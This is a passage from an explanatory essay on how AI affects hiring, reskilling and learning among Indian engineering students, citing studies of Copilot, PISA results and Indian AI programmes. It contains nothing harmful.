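The best causal evidence comes from companies based in the Americas and Europe. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 multinationals that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

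All the companies already used GitHub to manage their code, and each reviewed its contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed. Companies with earlier reviews tended to buy Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Comparing early and late reviewers therefore separates Copilot's effect from a slump that hit everyone.

At companies that bought Copilot because of a review, it had cut technical hiring by an estimated 29 per cent after a year. That would take an average company from about 55 new technical staff a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent. Raymond and Dillon found no clear fall in hiring of experienced software engineers or of systems and infrastructure engineers, and no increase in departures.

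Copilot still explains only part of the slowdown. Technical hiring at these companies fell by 29 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 per cent of that fall to Copilot. They reach the highest figure by assuming that Copilot had the same effect on every company that bought it. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom could explain much of the rest.

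The results for India are much less certain. Many of these companies employ engineers there, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that a contract review reduced technical hiring in India by about 6 per cent. But the margin of error runs from about a 35 per cent fall to about a 36 per cent rise, so the estimate is almost no help in judging whether Indian engineers did better or worse than those at headquarters.

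*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) compares 13 listed Indian IT firms. After 2022, annual staff growth fell from 8.3 to 3.1 per cent at the firms whose work AI can most easily do. Growth stayed near 7.7 per cent at engineering research firms, whose work is less exposed. The gap suggests that AI caused the slowdown, because a general slump should have hurt both groups. But clients may have cut spending on ordinary IT services first, and the main statistical estimate, which covers all 13 firms, is too imprecise to rule that out.

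Data over a longer period are more encouraging. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the government's labour force survey to track employment from 2018 to 2025. In that time, India added about 2.4 million wage jobs for software, database and network professionals, whose occupations are among the most exposed to AI. But much of that growth came before ChatGPT, and the total doesn't show how beginners fared.

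Together, these studies suggest that AI and weak demand have both reduced entry-level hiring in India, but nobody can yet say how much each has contributed. Raymond and Dillon's data ends in mid-2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions. Newer tools can carry out whole programming tasks, so AI probably now accounts for a larger share of the decline.

### Does reskilling help?

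Reskilling is most likely to help students who move away from routine coding. Respondents to Mishra and colleagues' survey most often named data entry, manual testing and entry-level programming as declining skills, but they also reported rising demand for software developers overall. Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026) reports that tech job openings in India fell to a 28-month low in June, while demand for AI, cloud and cybersecurity skills held up. HCLTech now pays some graduates with specialised skills up to Rs 18 lakh ($19,000) a year, according to The New Indian Express' *HCLTech raises fresher pay for specialised skills as AI reshapes campus hiring* (2026).

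Ahmed and colleagues found that the extra pay from more education is shrinking, so a certificate alone is worth less than it was. Between 2018 and 2025, median real wages rose by 22.6 per cent for professionals but fell by about 20 per cent for technicians and associate professionals, so a qualification that leads only to jobs in the second group may not pay off.

AI may weaken certificates further. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026), a study of Indian engineering students, draws on the economist Michael Spence's theory that employers can use a qualification to judge candidates only if weaker candidates find it harder to get. If a chatbot can do the coursework, almost anyone can get the certificate. A working project that the student can explain and change in front of an interviewer is more convincing.

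Evaluations of training programmes give mixed results. In a 2017 review, the World Bank economist David McKenzie found that for every 100 people offered vocational training in developing countries, only two or three got a job they would not otherwise have had. Lawrence Katz and colleagues found much larger gains in American programmes that screened applicants, trained them for jobs in a particular industry and put them in touch with employers. Participants' earnings rose by 14 to 39 per cent in the year after training. Few people in either group resembled an Indian engineering graduate, but the contrast suggests that students are better off choosing a course that puts them in touch with employers.

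India's main public programme, FutureSkills PRIME, teaches IT workers new technologies. It is large, but many people don't finish it. By August 2025, more than 1.85 million people had signed up and about 337,000 (18 per cent) had completed a course, according to PIB, although some of the others may still have been studying. PIB doesn't report how many found better jobs.

Employers aren't filling the gap. Only 4 per cent of the firms that Mishra and colleagues surveyed had trained more than half their staff in AI skills. The firms blamed cost and a shortage of good trainers.

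Reskilling also works better for one student than for all of them. If TCS plans to hire 25,000 graduates, a student who learns cloud computing has a better chance of getting hired, but TCS won't hire 50,000 just because twice as many students learned it. More skilled graduates could attract new work to India over time, but that wouldn't help this year's class much.

Even well-prepared students need somewhere to gain experience. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) points out that juniors used to learn judgement from simple tasks that AI can now do, such as reviewing basic contracts and writing standard code. It suggests that new staff could start by checking and correcting AI's work. If firms hire fewer juniors instead, India could run short of experienced workers, a risk industry experts raised in CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026). Companies like Sarvam would then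 struggle to find senior engineers in the 2030s.

### What can a student experiment with?

A student in India can do serious experiments for very little money. The GPU prices in the table are the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised rates.

| Tool | Cost to the student | Good for | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude account | Nothing | Explanations, coding help, trying out ideas | A foreign company, which may train on the chats |
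| Small open-weight model | Nothing, on a good enough laptop | Seeing how a model works; adapting it | The student, once it is downloaded |
| Subsidised GPU | About Rs 30 to Rs 102 an hour | Training small models | An Indian cloud company, using foreign chips |
| Public data from AIKosh or AI4Bharat | Usually nothing | Work on Indian languages and problems | The student, within the licence |

Suppose a student wants to train a language model from scratch with 100 million parameters, on 2 billion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes:

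6 × 100 million × 2 billion = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak would finish in just over an hour, for about Rs 115. Small models use chips less efficiently and first attempts usually fail, so a few thousand rupees is a more realistic budget. The model would write poor Hindi, but the student would have prepared data, trained a tokenizer and found out why training runs go wrong. Those are the skills Raghavan means when he says India must understand AI from the foundations.

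Students may find it harder to get a GPU than to pay for one, since they have to apply for the subsidy and may get only a short lease. The government is also setting up AI and data labs that may suit beginners better, many in smaller cities. By October 2025, 30 of the planned 570 labs had launched, according to PIB.

Foreign chatbots are the easiest tools to start with, but Raghavan warns against them. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a student who uses ChatGPT to debug a Marathi speech model may reduce India's dependence later, even though they add a little to it today. The student can also turn off training on their chats and switch to another chatbot in minutes. Losing the ability to write or check the code without a chatbot would be more worrying.

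### Do chatbots help students learn?

Chatbots seem to help students who use them for explanations and hints, and to harm students who have the chatbots do their work. The largest body of data comes from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2025 round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies (OECD, 2026).

Students who never or almost never used AI to draft their writing assignments scored 509 in science, while those who did so almost every day scored 481. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) equates that gap, which is adjusted for family background, to about a year and a half of teaching.

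Moderate use looks much less harmful than daily use. Hong (2026) reports in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* that students who used AI weekly to begin researching a new topic did about as well as those who didn't use it, while daily users did worse. What schools teach may matter too. *What AI is doing to how children learn* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that scores were lower where AI wrote the essay, unless lessons had taught students to check its work.

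None of this proves that chatbots lower scores. Students who are already struggling may use them more often, and the OECD warns that the pattern may reflect who uses AI and how. Reading and maths scores were also falling before ChatGPT existed.

An experiment in a Turkish high school is better evidence of cause. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students maths problems to practise. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some had no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken unaided. Students given hints did about as well on the exam as those who practised without AI.

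The PISA and Turkish students were younger than Raghavan's audience, but the same advice probably applies to engineering students. They should try a problem first, then ask the chatbot for a hint, and make sure they can solve a similar problem without its help. Otherwise they may graduate unable to judge whether AI-written code is correct, at a time when companies are losing interest in beginners who can only write code.

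### Can students build AI for India?

India has plenty of people who can use AI in products but few who do advanced research on it. Suri describes a common path, in which a student takes a first degree in India, goes to the United States or Europe for graduate study and stays there to work. As of 2022, about four in five of India's top AI researchers were still leaving.

This emigration fits Raghavan's comparison with cotton better than data does, because a researcher who moves to California can't also work full-time in Bengaluru. India often pays for part of the researcher's education at a public institute, then pays to use the models they help build. Some researchers return with valuable experience, as Raghavan did.

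To keep more of the best people in India, Suri recommends four to six research centres with internationally competitive pay and good facilities, and 25 to 30 universities that train top researchers. He criticises the government for planning to add AI courses without asking why they leave. His recommendations are plausible, but they aren't evidence of what has brought people back.

Suri also cites the AI laboratory that Facebook opened in Paris about a decade ago as a way to keep researchers in a country. Two of Mistral's three founders worked there, so a foreign company's laboratory helped produce France's leading AI developer. Foreign research laboratories in Bengaluru could do the same for India if some of their staff leave to start companies.

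The government's fellowships have started slowly. IndiaAI FutureSkills, which is separate from FutureSkills PRIME, plans to support 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students. By July 2025 just over 200 students had received fellowships, about 1.5 per cent of the planned total. The number has probably risen since.

The 500 doctoral places could matter most. A team as small as Sarvam's can build a large model, so even a few dozen good researchers who stayed in India would make a difference. But a doctorate usually takes at least four years, and many graduates will leave if the best jobs are still abroad.

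### What is beyond a student's control?

A student's choice of what to learn doesn't change how much research India funds. Researchers and students together have received only about Rs 10 crore of the IndiaAI Mission's approved computing subsidies, while Sarvam's project cost almost 25 times as much. The final training run for Sarvam's largest model took about 600,000 times as much computing as the student's model above, a gap that no student can close through personal effort.

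Students also cannot decide who employs them. A graduate who learns to train models may find that the best offer in Bengaluru comes from an American company. Taking it is reasonable, and the graduate will probably learn a lot, but India then gains an AI engineer without gaining more models of its own. The advice will reduce dependence only if Indian companies and universities offer work worth staying for.

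Individual effort matters most in the smaller languages. A Maithili speaker can record conversations, correct transcripts or write test questions that a foreign laboratory would struggle to produce. A few students could build a good public test of how well AI models handle Santali in a term, and any developer, Indian or foreign, could use it to find where its model fails.
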